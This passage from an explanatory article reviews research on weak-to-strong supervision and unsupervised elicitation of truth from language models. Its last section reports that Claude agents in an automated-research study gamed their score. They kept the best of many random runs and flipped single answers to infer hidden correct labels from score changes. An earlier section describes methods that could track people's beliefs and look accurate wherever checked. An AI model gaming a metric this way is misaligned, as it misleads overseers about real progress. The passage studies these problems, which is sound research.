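| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | correct ones | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | correct ones | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | correct ones | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless? | one person's choice for each pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |

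People were right about the blog posts only 60 percent of the time, so on that task the model's own labels were much more accurate than human labels would have been. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. Another reward model judged the two versions, so the comparison doesn't directly show which was right more often.

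The researchers compared the method's labels, some of which were wrong, with labels that contained as many random errors. The random errors did more harm, though they usually do less. The method's errors were probably less harmful because the model was already inclined to make them. Training on them teaches it little new, whereas random errors pull it away from concepts it already has.

The method failed on a preference that Wen and colleagues invented, for poems that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing because its concept of a good poem did not include mentioning the sun. Similarly, if a labeler's "cat" really did cover distant raccoons, a method that never used her labels could not detect this.

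Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this kind, and probes trained on easy labeled questions, on harder material. When they added a remark to math problems saying that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2. On statements by politicians and others, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even though the prompt asked about the facts.

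So the shortest description in a model's language may capture something other than truth, such as what somebody believes. That alternative is worrying because an AI that labeled statements by what people believe would look accurate wherever people could check. Combining the methods, or averaging many different probes, only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues point out that standard tests hide the problem because truth is usually what varies most prominently in them. Where nobody has correct labels, the method could fail without anyone noticing.

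Their other tests removed more of the conditions that make the task easier. In one, the methods had to pick out malicious computer commands after training on examples that were all or nearly all safe. No method that relied on those examples ranked a malicious command below a safe one more than 75 percent of the time, but a probe trained on an easy labeled task did so 87 percent of the time with the larger of two models. In another test, the researchers mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the math.

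### Models that make the same mistakes

If one model's concept of truth is unreliable, comparing several models might help correct the errors. The calculation that recovered Dora's, Erik's and Fay's error rates from how often they agreed would also work for models, but only if the models' mistakes were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two models did this more often if they came from the same developer, shared a basic design, or were both accurate. So as models improve, their remaining mistakes seem to become more alike.

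In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Among people, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens.

If the errors of three forecasters have equal variance and each pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + 2*r*)/3 times the variance for one forecaster. Averaging therefore reduces the variance by 67 percent when the errors are independent, by 53 percent when *r* is 0.2, and by only 15 percent when *r* is 0.77, so using three models with errors that correlated is little better than using one.

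Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities that one can only calculate roughly. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question, so averaging them removes the scatter. But different models' averages were off in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme cases counted for less. An audit found too few errors in the answer key to explain most of this pattern.

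A student may also agree with its supervisor's mistake because both learned from similar text, in which case it would have made the mistake without the supervisor's labels. The confidence loss would then reinforce the mistake, since the student's own prediction is wrong too. Shared mistakes are likely to matter more when people are the supervisors, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

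### Nine AI researchers with access to a score

The highest recovery so far comes from methods that AI agents devised. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work with a dataset of chatbot answers that people had compared. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days on four published methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent after five more days. Their work cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

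Several of the agents' methods estimate which weak labels to trust. One, which recovered 78 percent, models how the supervisor's chance of error depends on the case, then combines the supervisor's labels with the strong model's predictions to estimate the correct answer. Another, explicitly based on MDL, assumes that the labels the supervisor is most confident about follow the simplest pattern, so it trains the strong model on those first and then adds the rest. It recovered 68 percent, which is good evidence that a preference for simple patterns can filter out a weak model's errors. Both methods should do worse on mistakes that the supervisor makes confidently and the strong model shares.

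The agents' best method also worked on separate sets of math and coding questions, but another method Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried worked only on the math questions. When they applied the method that models the supervisor's errors to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They think the strong model's predictions, as they had measured them, were too weak a signal to correct the labels.

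The agents also had help that nobody would have in the real case. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see what share of the gap they had recovered, a score computed from those labels. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Some changed a single answer and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose or fell. On the coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student.

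Capping submissions at any practical number didn't prevent this, because the agents used the ones they had more carefully. Human researchers also depend on correct labels, but less heavily. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. If the labelers were people judging answers beyond their understanding, researchers would have to score methods against those people's judgments. A method that copied the labelers' systematic errors would then score better than one that corrected them.
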